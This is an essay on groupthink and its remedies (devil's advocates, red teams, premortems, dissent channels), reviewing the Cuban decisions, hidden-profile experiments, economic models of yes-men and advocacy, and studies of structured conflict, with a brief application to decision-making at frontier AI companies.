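# Devil's advocates, red teams and dissent channels as remedies for insular decision groups

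## Why closed groups go wrong and what the remedies are

Governments and companies leave many of their largest decisions to small groups, such as a president with a dozen advisers or a chief executive with a board. Some of these groups are insular: their members share beliefs and sources and seldom hear informed disagreement. Insular groups often stop testing their own plans, so organisations have devised formal ways to produce criticism. The best known is the devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against the favoured plan, whatever they believe. Others include red teams that attack a plan, exercises in which planners imagine that it has failed, official channels for dissenting staff, and review by outsiders.

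### Groupthink and the two Cuban decisions

In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy approved a CIA plan to land 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Within three days of the landing, Castro's troops had killed or captured nearly all of them, according to *Why Making the Decisions the Right Way Is More Important* in Ivey Business Journal. Kennedy's advisers were very able, and the American psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink*, ruled out stupidity as the explanation for the failure. He proposed a process he called groupthink, a name he meant to sound Orwellian, in which the wish for agreement in a cohesive group can keep its members from appraising the alternatives realistically.

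*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) charts Janis's finished theory as a causal chain. It starts with cohesion, which Janis thought necessary but not sufficient for groupthink. The danger grows if the group is isolated, if its leader pushes a view, if no rules require methodical procedure, and if the members have similar backgrounds and ideology. It grows further when members are under stress and see little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's, and when recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma have lowered their self-esteem.

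Closed groups that go wrong show eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They press doubters to conform, censor themselves and mistake silence for unanimity, and some become "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader. The resulting decisions have seven defects: the group considers too few alternatives and too few objectives, doesn't re-examine the option it chose or those it rejected, searches poorly for information, reads selectively what it finds, and makes no contingency plans.

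Janis found most of this in the Bay of Pigs meetings. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, wrote a memorandum against the invasion but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to press his objections any further. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group. The president asked sceptical questions, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately, and when he polled the room at the most important meeting he did not call on Schlesinger.

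Eighteen months later, when the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba, Kennedy ran his meetings differently. According to Ivey Business Journal, he set aside deference to rank, told advisers to consider the whole problem, not just their department's part, brought in junior officials and outside experts, and stayed away from many early meetings. One subgroup wrote the case for an air strike and another the case for a naval blockade, and each criticised the other's paper. Kennedy also told Robert Kennedy and his aide Theodore Sorensen to act as devil's advocates and challenge every important assumption. Janis drew on this case and the planning of the Marshall Plan for nine recommendations, the sixth of which is to use a devil's advocate.

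President Kennedy taped many of the meetings, and the recordings undercut parts of the story. White (2007), in *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found from the transcripts that on the first day Robert Kennedy favoured an invasion and wondered aloud about a pretext ("sink the Maine again or something"). George Ball, an under secretary of state, was the first to compare a surprise air strike with Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy took up the argument two days later. Sheldon Stern, who heard the tapes as historian at the Kennedy Library, is harsher in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*. He describes Robert Kennedy as a hawk throughout and stresses that the president, against almost unanimous advice, secretly agreed to trade missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba.

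One of the two official challengers began by pressing for the most dangerous option. The idea White regards as crucial came from Ball's sincere dissent, meaning that he held the view he argued. The new procedure may still have helped. But Kennedy changed at least six things at once, with the earlier disaster fresh in everyone's mind, and one case cannot show which change was responsible for any improvement.

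### What the critics found

Psychologists had trouble producing groupthink in the laboratory. In an early experiment that Aldag and Fuller describe, Flowers (1977) gave student teams a school personnel crisis to solve and trained their leaders to be either open or domineering. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members already knew each other, the experiment's proxy for cohesion, made no difference. Leana (1985) found more self-censorship in the less cohesive teams, the reverse of what Janis predicted. Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tested the whole model and none whose results all agreed with it. The predicted effect of domineering leadership had the most consistent support, but they point out that this effect is nearly true by definition, because a leader who shuts off alternatives will get an incomplete survey of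 them.

In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink, and few of the experiments among them had produced the poor decisions that the theory predicts. In *Organizational Tonypandy*, Fuller and Aldag (1998) said they were playing devil's advocate and called the quarter-century of groupthink research an unfortunate episode. That probably goes too far, because the experiments were poor tests of a theory about cabinets in a crisis. They gave students invented problems, often in groups with no shared past and nothing at stake.

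The historical cases also have a weakness, because Janis mostly picked fiascos and looked for symptoms in them. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know an outcome was bad infer that the process was bad too. The Bay of Pigs fits Janis's account less well than it once did. In 1998, Kramer used newer records to argue that political motives shaped the decision more than group loyalty did, and that Kennedy judged his options largely by how much they would hurt him politically. If Kramer is right, more disagreement in the meetings might have changed little.

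### Four separate failures

It seems safer to set the syndrome aside and look at particular faults, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In some groups, people keep their doubts to themselves because, according to Fortune (2015), they expect punishment and a damaged reputation if they depart from the majority's position. Janis thought instead that members of a close group absorb its norms until they suppress their own criticism without meaning to. Permission to speak helps people who are holding back an objection, but does little for those who have talked themselves out of it. Both probably occur. According to Aldag and Fuller's summary, McCauley (1989) reread Janis's cases and found that in two of six groupthink decisions, people went along in public without agreeing in private.

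A group can fail even without fear or loyalty, because each member knows things the others don't. Stasser and Titus (1985) give an example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Three people must choose between A and B. Together they know seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B, all equally convincing. All three know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. The other six facts for A are split among them, two each. Each member therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B, although the pooled facts favour A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

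Discussion often fails to fix this, because a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. Suppose each person independently mentions each fact they know 30% of the time. A fact known to all three then surfaces in about 66% of discussions (1 − 0.7³), and a fact known to one in only 30%. On average, the group will mention 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A. Stasser and Titus add that people are also biased toward recalling and arguing for whatever supports the option they already prefer.

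In one experiment, students in groups of four chose a student body president from three candidates. The best candidate had eight good points, and the others had four each. When every member had read all the information, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When each member had read only two of that candidate's good points, groups tended to choose whoever had the most support at the start. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid people for the right answer, but their groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing.

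Sharing all the facts seems necessary for a group to decide well, but not sufficient. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that the quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people the record of a discussion in which every fact had come out, and they still hardly ever solved the problem, because they had formed a preference from their partial information and judged the new facts in light of it.

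Errors that everyone in a group shares are harder to correct, because members cannot expose them by speaking candidly or pooling what they know. The planners of the Bay of Pigs expected Cubans to rise against Castro and the exiles to be able to retreat to the mountains, which were nearly eighty miles away over rough ground. Kennedy's advisers took such assumptions from the CIA and had no other source in the room. Agreement among people who rely on one source adds little evidence, and likelihood ratios can be used to calculate how little.

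Finally, a group may hear an objection and ignore it. Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to address the assembled policy-makers about the Bay of Pigs plan. Fulbright spoke against it, and when he finished, the president moved to the next item. Lyndon Johnson ignored objections in an almost friendly way. Janis reports that Johnson greeted his aide Bill Moyers, a known doubter about Vietnam, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Moyers could object as long as he didn't question fundamental assumptions and kept his doubts inside the group.

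### The remedies

| Remedy | Procedure | Failure it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One person argues against the favoured plan on assignment, whatever they believe | Doubts nobody voices |
| Premortem | Planners assume that their plan has already failed and write down why | Doubts nobody voices; some facts nobody shares |
| Dialectical inquiry | The group debates a second plan, with opposite assumptions, against the first | Errors everybody shares, where they lie in the assumptions |
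| Competitive analysis | Two teams receive the same evidence, report separately and then confront each other | Errors everybody shares, where they lie in the reading of the evidence |
| Decision red team | A separate group attacks a plan, estimate or decision | Errors everybody shares, if the team has knowledge of its own |
| Outside review | Qualified people who do not report to those deciding examine the decision and its evidence | Errors everybody shares |
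| Dissent channel | Staff send disagreement by an official route to senior leaders, who are supposed to answer without retaliating | Doubts nobody voices; objections that leaders ignore |

A decision red team differs from the "red teams" that probe an AI model for harmful behaviour. The CIA's 1976 Team B exercise on Soviet forces is the famous case of competitive analysis. The US State Department has had a dissent channel since the Vietnam War.

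The right-hand column describes aims, and who the critics are matters as much as which procedure is used. A devil's advocate who has read the same briefings as everyone else can say what others are afraid to say but cannot supply facts the group lacks. Outsiders can, but Janis warned that involving them raises the risk of leaks, and that open criticism can drag on when a crisis needs a quick answer. Only the dissent channel, by definition, includes a reply to objections, while the other procedures produce criticism that the leader is free to ignore.

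An adviser told to "play devil's advocate" in a meeting usually has the original devil's advocate's duty to object, but not his office or the formal procedure around it. The name is a nickname for the promoter of the faith, an official in the Catholic Church's procedure for declaring saints. From the 13th century the Church examined candidates through a contest between two opposing parties before a judge, and in 1631 Pope Urban VIII named Antonio Cerri the first permanent promoter, according to Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith*. Under the Church's 1917 legal code, the promoter made sure that the inquiry gathered all useful evidence and followed the rules. He set out his objections, and the candidate's side responded to them.

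The Church later reduced the office's role. Many of those involved found the old procedure cumbersome and wanted historians' methods in place of a trial. *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (John Paul II, 1983) has the promoter chair the meeting of theologians, vote in it and report on it, but lists no duty to oppose. Gray thinks the adversarial principle is still useful for a careful examination.

These questions bear on frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few executives and senior researchers at such a company can decide how much testing a model needs and whether it is safe enough to release, while much of the risk falls on people with no part in the decision. These decision-makers often share a technical background and a belief in the company's mission, they work under competitive pressure, and commercial secrecy keeps much of the evidence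 inside the company. All four failures could occur there. An employee may keep a doubt quiet or see management dismiss it, one team may have a test result that another needs but never sees, and everyone may trust the same flawed test.

### Measuring whether a remedy works

Researchers have judged these procedures by the number of reasons a group produces, its members' confidence, the quality of the decision and, less often, what happened afterwards. The number of reasons is the easiest to measure but the least informative. It rises almost automatically when people are told to list objections, and the new objections may repeat each other or be too minor to change the decision.

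A group's confidence can rise for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Stasser and Titus describe a group whose members all know the same facts before they meet. Discussion reassures them that they have missed nothing, so they leave more confident in the same choice. Members who share an error would get the same reassurance.

Judging the quality of a decision requires an independent standard, such as a puzzle with a known answer or a rating by experts. In the hidden-profile work, "best" means only the option that the group's pooled information supports, and Stasser and Titus note that this need not be the correct one. A group could pool all its information and still be wrong because that information was bad.

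People care about outcomes, but outcomes depend partly on luck. A plan with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five, however well the group chose it, and nobody sees what the rejected plan would have done. A single organisation also makes too few large decisions for the luck to average out.

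## What a critic can add in theory

Because a single outcome is such weak evidence, it helps to calculate beforehand how much a critic could add. The two calculations below use invented numbers to show how the value of another voice depends on a few assumptions about the group's members.

### Errors that insiders share

Suppose several advisers estimate the same quantity, such as the number of soldiers defending a beach. Each estimate has an error with variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and the errors of any two advisers have correlation r. If r is 0 their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 they all make the same mistake. The average of n estimates then has variance

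r + (1 − r)/n

One can think of each adviser's error as the sum of two parts. One part, with variance r, comes from what the advisers have in common, perhaps an intelligence report that all of them read. The rest, with variance 1 − r, is the adviser's own. Averaging the estimates of n advisers reduces the variance of the personal part to (1 − r)/n, which shrinks as the group grows, but leaves the common part unchanged.

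With r = 0.6, nine insiders give a variance of 0.644. A tenth lowers it only to 0.640, and no number of insiders can lower it below 0.6. The nine are equivalent to about 1.55 independent advisers (1/0.644).

Suppose the group adds one outsider who is as error-prone as any insider, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs. The best combination gives the outsider's estimate 39% of the weight and the insiders' average 61%, which lowers the variance to about 0.39. Even a less accurate outsider, with an error variance of 4 instead of 1, would lower it to about 0.56, which is less than any number of insiders could achieve alone.

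The gain depends heavily on how much weight the group gives the outsider. If it treats the outsider as one voice in ten, the variance is about 0.53, and the group gets less than half of the possible gain. The full gain requires a weight of 39%, which is a lot of influence for a newcomer, and an insular group seems unlikely to grant it. An outsider who has read only the group's own briefings may also share its errors, and would then add little more than a tenth insider would.

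So far the common error has been random, as likely to be too high as too low, but insiders may also lean the same way every time. If they all tend to put the number of defenders 500 too low, their average will be 500 too low, however many insiders there are. Giving an unbiased outsider 39% of the weight would cut this bias to about 300.

People can also make the same error without a common source, through wishful thinking. In Bénabou's (2013) model, from a paper also titled *Groupthink*, people enjoy looking forward to a good future, and they choose how to interpret and remember public warnings about it. Denial can spread when colleagues' denial makes the real prospects worse, because the truth then becomes harder to face. More such warnings would not help the group much.

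A real committee also doesn't know its own r. Its members see that they agree, but a high r produces agreement just as well as accuracy does.

### What an objection reveals

Groups often have to decide whether to go ahead with a plan. Suppose that 20 of every 100 plans are bad, and that a sincere critic objects to 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The critic then objects to 12 bad plans and 8 good ones, so an objection raises the chance that a plan is bad from 20% to 60%. The critic stays silent about 8 bad plans and 72 good ones, so silence lowers the chance to 10%.

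| Critic | Objects to bad plans | Objects to good plans | Chance the plan is bad after an objection | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and free to speak | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Sincere but afraid | 6% | 1% | 60% | 19% |
| Assigned | 100% | 100% | 20% | Never silent |

The strength of an objection as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the 60% objection rate for bad plans divided by the 10% rate for good ones, or 6. An objection multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by this ratio. The odds start at 1 to 4 and become 6 to 4, a 60% chance that the plan is bad. If a second critic reviews the plan independently and also objects, the odds rise to 36 to 4, a 90% chance. If the second critic only repeats the first, the ratio for that objection is 1 and the chance stays at 60%.

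An assigned critic objects to good and bad plans alike, so the group can learn only from the critic's arguments. Suppose 20% of plans are bad, and the critic finds a convincing argument against 60% of bad plans and, being a good debater, against 30% of good ones. A convincing argument then raises the chance that a plan is bad to 33%, and a weak one lowers it to 12.5%. The weak argument may be the more useful result, since a critic who tried hard and found little has given the group some reassurance. This works only if the critic did try and the listeners can tell a good argument from a bad one. Whether listeners respond differently to assigned and sincere critics is an empirical question.

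Fear makes a critic's silence less informative, but it affects the objections less. Suppose a diplomat expects to lose a promotion for sending a dissenting cable, and now objects to only 6% of bad plans and 1% of good ones. The ratio is still 6, so an objection is rarer but means as much as before. But the diplomat now stays silent on nearly 19 of the 20 bad plans, so silence lowers the estimated chance that a plan is bad only from 20% to about 19%. A leader who doesn't know about the fear will read the silence as a 10% risk, when the actual risk is almost twice that.

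A critic's objection matters only if it can change the decision. On these numbers, a single sincere objection leaves the plan less than 70% likely to be bad, so a leader who would drop it only at 70% or more is being consistent in going ahead.

### Why advisers agree with the boss

The calculation took the critic's objection rates as given, but those rates depend on how hard the critic looks and how honestly the critic reports. Economists have modeled both.

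Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how a reasonable incentive to work can teach employees to agree with their boss. In the model, as described in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a part in a design. An employee can estimate it too, more accurately with more work. The boss also has a rougher estimate. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so she can reward the employee only for coming close to her own estimate.

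Paying an employee for matching his boss's estimate can encourage him to work, because both estimates scatter around the same truth. If each has an error variance of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the expected squared gap between them is 2. An employee who works until his own variance is 0.25 cuts the gap to 1.25. But if he can find out the boss's figure, he can repeat it, cut the gap to zero and skip the work. She then pays him without learning anything new. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort so that its employees stay honest.

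Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed that such a trade-off exists. They found that a well-designed contract can get both full effort and a truthful report. This is a fair objection to the theory, but it is probably little help to a cabinet or a board, whose members don't work under such finely tuned contracts.

Real committees depart from the model in other ways. The truth often comes out, as it did within three days at the Bay of Pigs, and a leader can then promote the people who were right, though by then it is too late to change the plan. Advisers may also care about the decision itself as well as their careers. And a boss in the position Prendergast describes should hide her opinion for as long as possible, but *Why Yes Men* points out that bosses surrounded by yes men usually announce theirs. It also suggests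 that these bosses have superiors who take disagreement between a manager and the staff as a sign that the manager is no good. If so, teaching the boss about yes men won't change much, because the boss gains from having them.

Competition for promotion can have the same effect as incentive pay. In Nyman and Cummins's model in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, rivals for a promotion lean too far towards their supervisor's view when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. Large, rare and secret decisions seem to fit those conditions.

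Some people also disagree to look competent. According to Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men*, a person may defy an instruction for this reason when nobody else can assess their information. In the calculation above, such behavior adds objections to good plans and lowers the likelihood ratio, so even a voluntary objection can be weaker evidence than it seems.

### Paying people to take sides

A leader could instead hire people to argue opposite cases. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained why this can work better than asking one impartial person to investigate both. In their model, a decision maker must choose plan A, plan B or the status quo. Good evidence may exist for either plan, both or neither. An agent who makes the effort to investigate one plan has some chance of finding evidence for it. The decision maker wants A if there is evidence only for A, B if there is evidence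 only for B, and the status quo if there is evidence for both or neither. Effort and evidence are too hard to verify to be written into a contract, so the agents' pay can depend only on the decision.

Under such a contract, an impartial investigator has little reason to be thorough. Conflicting pieces of evidence cancel out, so the investigator gains no more from finding both than from finding nothing (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003, *Sequential Advocacy*).

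Suppose the agent can search for evidence for A and for B, each search has a 30% chance of success, and he gets a bonus if the decision moves away from the status quo. One search earns the bonus 30% of the time. Searching both sides earns it 42% of the time, because the decision moves only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search costs as much as the first but adds only 12 percentage points to his chance of a bonus, so the bonus must be more than eight times the cost of a search to make him do both. His average pay is then 3.5 times the cost of a search, although he does only two. The problem is worse if he sees the first result before starting the second search. Once he has found evidence for A, he will stop, because evidence for B could only lose him the bonus. A bonus for keeping the status quo wouldn't help, since he could collect it without searching.

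With two advocates, the decision maker can offer each one a bonus if their side wins and nothing otherwise. Each wins 21% of the time after searching and never without searching, so a bonus of about 4.8 times the cost of a search is enough to get each of them to search. The average total pay is then two search costs, which exactly covers their work.

Beniers and colleagues noticed a weakness in using two opposing advocates when gathering evidence takes time. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can no longer win and stops looking, unless the decision maker also pays for a draw, which costs more. Beniers and colleagues suggest that the advocates take turns. For example, a spending ministry argues for a larger budget, and then the finance ministry looks for reasons to cut it, with a reward that depends on what the first ministry found. The finance ministry, as critic, can then earn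 something just by returning the decision to the status quo. However, taking turns delays the decision or, if there is no time to spare, leaves the decision maker with less information.

The usual devil's advocate works under none of these conditions. The group seldom rewards the critic for stopping a plan, and may resent it. The model predicts that a critic with no reward will not search for evidence and will raise only the objections that come to mind without effort. In the version that Beniers and colleagues analyse, advocates also cannot forge or conceal evidence, and the decision maker always follows it. An insular group already has a favourite plan, and its staff may have worked on that plan for months, while the critic has had an afternoon to examine it.

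A group can spend less on rewards by choosing a critic who already wants to win. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the model of Dewatripont and Tirole, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

### Advisers who already disagree

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, asked whether a difference of opinion is worth having even if the dissenter is no more able or better informed. In their model, a decision maker and an adviser both want a decision as close as possible to an unknown number, and their loss is the square of the distance. They differ only in what they expect the number to be, and each knows the other's view. The adviser can work to improve his chance of finding a piece of evidence, which he can hide but not falsify.

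Suppose the leader expects 0 and the adviser expects 1. Each is uncertain, with variance 1, and the evidence is equally noisy, so each would move halfway from their own expectation to whatever the evidence shows. Without evidence, the leader picks 0, which the adviser thinks is too low by 1. Evidence would narrow this gap to 0.5. If the leader sees whatever the adviser finds, the adviser gains 0.5 from lower uncertainty and another 0.75 (1² − 0.5²) from bringing the decision closer to his own view. An adviser who agreed with the leader would gain only the 0.5, so the dissenter has two and a half times as much reason to look for evidence.

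The drawback is that the dissenter may hide some results. An adviser who expects a high number will hide moderately low results but reveal a very low one, because it would convince him too. A leader who understands this becomes suspicious when he reports nothing and shifts her decision away from his view. That gives him another reason to find evidence he can report.

Che and Kartik show that if advisers always worked equally hard, a leader should pick one who agrees with her. When effort depends on motivation, she does better with at least some disagreement, because a small difference of opinion makes the adviser work harder and she loses almost nothing from any results the adviser hides. She should also keep the decision herself, since an adviser who can decide alone no longer has to persuade anyone. The disagreement should be about the facts, because an adviser who merely wants a different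 outcome has no reason to expect evidence to persuade her.

Their only data come from the US Supreme Court, where majority opinions tend to be longer when more justices dissent. This fits the idea that disagreement makes people argue harder, but difficult cases probably produce both dissents and long opinions.

The model offers less support for assigned critics. Che and Kartik remark, without a formal proof, that playing devil's advocate can make the other side work harder as long as nobody knows the critic's real opinion. Formally assigning the role comes close to telling the group that the objection may not be the critic's own view. A leader could perhaps assign someone whose opinion nobody knows, but a small group that has worked together for years may not have such a person.

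The decision maker in the basic model also weighs evidence correctly, which members of hidden-profile groups often failed to do. Che and Kartik consider a leader who sometimes ignores unwelcome evidence, and one who takes a surprising report as a sign that the adviser is incompetent. In both cases an adviser with extreme views expects his work to be wasted and makes less effort, so a moderate dissenter is the better choice. The model also leaves out punishment, and an adviser who could lose his job for disagreeing may decide that 0.75 is not worth the risk.

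### Staff who have to carry out the plan

Disagreement can discipline a leader even if nobody voices it. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a decision maker who has information and chooses a project, and an implementer who may know less but has to carry it out. Each has a favourite project, and "dissent" here means that their favourites differ.

Suppose the boss prefers project A, A and B are equally likely to be the right choice, and her evidence points to the right one 80% of the time. If the implementer also prefers A, she may choose it whatever the evidence shows, in which case he learns nothing from her choice and still gives A a 50% chance of being right. If he prefers B, he will put little effort into A unless he has a reason to believe in it, so she has to follow the evidence. When she does choose A, he can infer that it has an 80% chance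 of being right. Dissent therefore makes her use her information and makes her choice more credible. But people work less eagerly on a project they don't like, so too much dissent can ruin the execution of a good decision.

This mechanism requires an implementer whose effort matters and whom the boss can't easily replace. Kennedy's civilian advisers were not going to carry out the landing themselves, so their private doubts put no such pressure on him. Engineers at a frontier AI company may have more influence of this kind, since management needs them to build and release its models. But that influence disappears if those who disagree resign and the company replaces them with people who share management's view.

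## Experiments on assigned devil's advocates

Researchers can test whether groups learn from an assigned critic's arguments by giving some groups a critic and others none. This work goes back to 1969, when the management scholar Richard Mason published a study of dialectical inquiry, a debate between two opposed plans. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counted 52 studies of dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. The studies' results depend a good deal on what the researchers compared the critic with.

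### How the experiments work

In some early experiments, participants worked alone. Each repeatedly predicted a number from a few cues, for example a company's profit from its spending on advertising, research and wages. All participants first read an expert's report, which might claim that advertising matters most. Those in the devil's advocate condition also read a critique of the report's assumptions, while those in the dialectical condition also read a counter-report, which might claim that research matters most. The researchers then measured how close each participant's predictions came to the true figures.

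This design gives an exact score but differs greatly from a meeting, because the participant has no colleagues to fear or please and can't have a back-and-forth with a written critique. Schweiger and Finger (1984) noted that such experiments had given equivocal results, and their own data suggested that the order in which people received the material might matter. They seriously doubted that researchers had tested either method fairly.

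A second design uses a business case, a written description of a company and its problems. In Charles Schwenk's *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, individuals proposed strategies for such a company. Some had only an expert's proposal, while others also had a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical counter-plan, in writing or on videotape.

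Groups can also work on a case, and this version most closely resembles a real committee. Typically, half the group writes a recommendation and lists its assumptions. Under devil's advocacy, the other half attacks the recommendation, the first half revises it, and they repeat this until both halves accept the result. Under dialectical inquiry, the other half writes a rival recommendation from opposite assumptions, and the two halves debate before settling on one plan. Groups in the consensus condition simply talk until they agree. A business case has no single correct answer, so judges usually rate the quality of each group's recommendation.

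### Compared with an expert's report

By the late 1980s, reviewers disagreed about what these experiments had found. Schwenk tried to settle the dispute by statistically pooling the studies' results in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Strategic Management Journal, 1989), and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. In another meta-analysis (Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes, 1990), he found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's report alone.

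Valacich and Schwenk (1995) reported similar results from a later experiment in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*. They gave groups a case problem to solve, some face to face and others through computers. Groups with a devil's advocate's critique considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups with only an expert's report. They also did better than groups that used dialectical inquiry. Groups that communicated by computer considered more alternatives than face-to-face groups and liked the process more, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree.

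The tone of the criticism also matters. *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995) compared a calm, objective critique with an emotional, "carping" one. Both were written as consultants' reports, so no group member had to deliver them. People who read the objective critique made better decisions. Face-to-face groups given the carping critique considered the fewest alternatives and made the lowest-quality decisions, yet they needed the fewest rounds of voting to agree. Ease of agreement would therefore have been a misleading measure of how well these groups decided. The hostile report may have united them against its author, or they may have wanted to get an unpleasant exercise over with.

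These results show that a critique can improve on an unchallenged report, which is a fairly easy standard to meet. The report recommends one plan, and its readers have no particular reason to look for another. Almost anything that makes them reconsider might help, including a colleague who asks what else the company could do.

Suppose judges score decisions out of 100. Groups that have only the expert's report average 50, groups that discuss the case frankly average 60, and groups with a devil's advocate average 63. The devil's advocate groups score 13 points higher than the report-only groups, but 10 of those points come from frank discussion and only 3 from the assigned role. Researchers who left out the discussion groups could not separate the two effects.

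The expert condition is a low bar, but it is the right comparison for some real decisions. A board that approves a management proposal after a few polite questions is close to that condition, and so were Kennedy's advisers when the CIA brought them its invasion plan. Such a group could expect the larger gain from a formal critic, though it might get most of that gain just by discussing the proposal properly. For a group whose members already argue with each other, the question is whether a formal critic adds anything.

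### Compared with a frank discussion

The best-known experiments on that question come from David Schweiger, William Sandberg and their colleagues. In 1986, in the Academy of Management Journal, Schweiger, Sandberg and James Ragan reported that groups using either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their decisions and keep working together.

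Results from students might not hold for managers, so Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, recruited middle managers whose careers were advancing fast. The managers used their assigned method more than once so that the researchers could study the effect of practice. Both conflict methods again led to significantly better decisions than consensus, with no difference between the two. Managers in the conflict groups reported rethinking their own assumptions and recommendations more, but accepted their group's decision less.

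With practice, groups using any of the three methods made better decisions, reached them faster, re-examined their views more, and reacted more favourably to the process. An organisation that appoints a devil's advocate once, in an emergency, is therefore likely to benefit less than these experiments suggest. Practising ordinary discussion is also likely to bring some improvement, which makes it harder to credit later success to the devil's advocate.

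A group can score well just because one member is good. To check for this, Schweiger and Sandberg compared each group's work with its members' individual work in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (1989). Groups using either conflict method made better recommendations than their own best member, while consensus groups did not do significantly better than even their average member. This is some of the strongest evidence for structured conflict, because it suggests that arguing led groups to better recommendations than any member had produced alone.

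Other experiments found no advantage over discussion. In *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies*, 72 undergraduates worked in groups of six under devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or unstructured consensus, while trained observers watched for conflict. The three conditions did not differ significantly in decision quality, commitment to the decision, conflict over the task or personal conflict.

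That result is weak evidence by itself, because 72 people in groups of six make only 12 groups, or about four in each condition. With so few groups, two conditions must differ by about 1.7 standard deviations, close to the gap in average height between men and women, for the difference to be significant on the usual statistical test. If devil's advocacy raised quality by 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it more than four times in five.

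*Group strategic decision making* (1995), with a later journal version, *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), casts more doubt on the method. It compared dialectical inquiry with "constructive consensus" in groups that met online. The two produced equally effective decisions. Dialectical groups took significantly longer and believed they had evaluated the problem more deeply, while consensus groups accepted their decisions more readily and were more willing to work together again. It seems that a group can feel more thorough without making a better decision. The experiment had no devil's advocates, so it bears on them only indirectly, and structured argument may work less well when people type messages at different times.

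The evidence that a formal critic improves on a good discussion is therefore real but weaker than the evidence against relying on an unchallenged report. It comes largely from one group of researchers, and the true gain is probably smaller than in their experiments.

### Whether the critic should offer an alternative

Cosier, who ran several of the early experiments, identified the basic difference between the two conflict methods, which is that only dialectical inquiry requires somebody to specify another course of action. He suggested that a group might get the benefit of examining its assumptions from criticism alone. If he was right, devil's advocacy would usually be the better choice, since writing a serious second plan takes time and knowledge.

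The experiments haven't settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Valacich and Schwenk's groups did better with devil's advocacy, while Schweiger's managers did equally well with both methods. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to finish. In the 1986 experiment, the dialectical groups had produced the better assumptions.

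*The Boundaries Extended* (1991) replaced the written case with a computerised business game, played by final-year business students and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry put their companies in a better long-term position than either devil's advocacy or consensus. Players were also more satisfied with it, contrary to earlier findings. An alternative plan may be more useful in a game because play continues after the decision and players see how their choices turn out.

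Fjermestad found a similar split across the literature between laboratory experiments, which favour devil's advocacy, and case and field studies in organisations, which support dialectical inquiry. This may be because managers who know their company well can develop a real alternative, while students given an hour with an unfamiliar case can only invent one. But this evidence is a weak basis for choosing between the methods, because case studies usually lack a comparison group and a company that agrees to try an elaborate planning method may already have an open-minded leader.

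### When members hold different facts

A business case gives every member the same information, but in a hidden profile each member holds facts the others lack, and a critic might help by getting people to share them. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) tested this with a murder mystery devised by Garold Stasser, in which members receive different clues and can identify the culprit only by combining them.

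Roberto (2012) described the procedure in *Devil's Advocates*. Control groups discussed the mystery under Stasser's original instructions. In each of the other groups, the researchers assigned one member to question assumptions, probe people's thinking and encourage them to think differently. These groups solved the mystery much more effectively, but they also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the task.

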